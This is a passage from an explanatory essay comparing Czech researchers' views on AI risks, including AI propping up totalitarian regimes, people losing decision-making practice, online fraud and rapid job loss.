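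Romportl's other reason is political. Totalitarian regimes have been bad at innovating, and he argues that AI can now make up for this. A regime that no longer needs free-thinking people to keep up with its rivals could last forever. The mechanism is plausible, since fear of punishment discourages people from proposing new ideas and AI has no such fear. But regimes also fall because of lost wars or succession struggles, and better technology wouldn't remove those causes.

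In a podcast that AIweb (2025) summarised, Šedivý described AI's opportunities as well as its risks and compared it to biotechnology and nuclear energy.

Pěchouček told Goldbergerová that the biggest danger is that people gradually lose the ability to make decisions for themselves, while change comes too fast for society to adapt. He is not afraid of the science-fiction scenario in which AI takes over the world. People could lose this ability without any AI acting against its users, because they get a little less practice each time they hand over a decision to save effort. According to CTU (2026), he also warns of more sophisticated online fraud, programs that influence how people think, and a possible "brutal transformation" of the labour market.

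He and Šedivý expect jobs to change in the same direction, but "brutal" implies much faster change than CIIRC's "gradually". A profession can shrink over twenty years mostly through retirement and reduced hiring, but if it shrinks over three, employers have to dismiss people in the middle of their careers.

Šedivý's known remarks are closer to Pěchouček's concerns than to Romportl's, because they deal with work, competitiveness and Europe's position. But CIIRC's five points don't establish that he rejects Romportl's warning, or that he has considered it. His demonstration for managers could also illustrate the problem Pěchouček describes. Managers keep control of the decision if they use the charts to ask better questions, but if they stop reading the underlying reports because a chart is always ready, the program's selection will in effect determine what they know about their region.
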